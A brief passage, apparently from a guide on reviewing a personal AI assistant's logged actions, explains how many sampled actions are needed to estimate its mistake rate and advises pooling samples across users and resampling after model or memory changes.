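A sample of 299 actions is also too small to measure the rate of mistakes precisely. If the reviewer found three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the reviewer would need to check roughly 1,500 actions.

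If one person's assistant takes ten such actions a week, collecting 299 will take about 30 weeks. A designer can collect them faster by pooling actions from many users, but should take only a few from each, because a single badly worded rule could cause dozens of mistakes for one person and none for anyone else. The designer should also draw a new sample after changing the model or its memory system, because the old log only covers the assistant as it was before the change.
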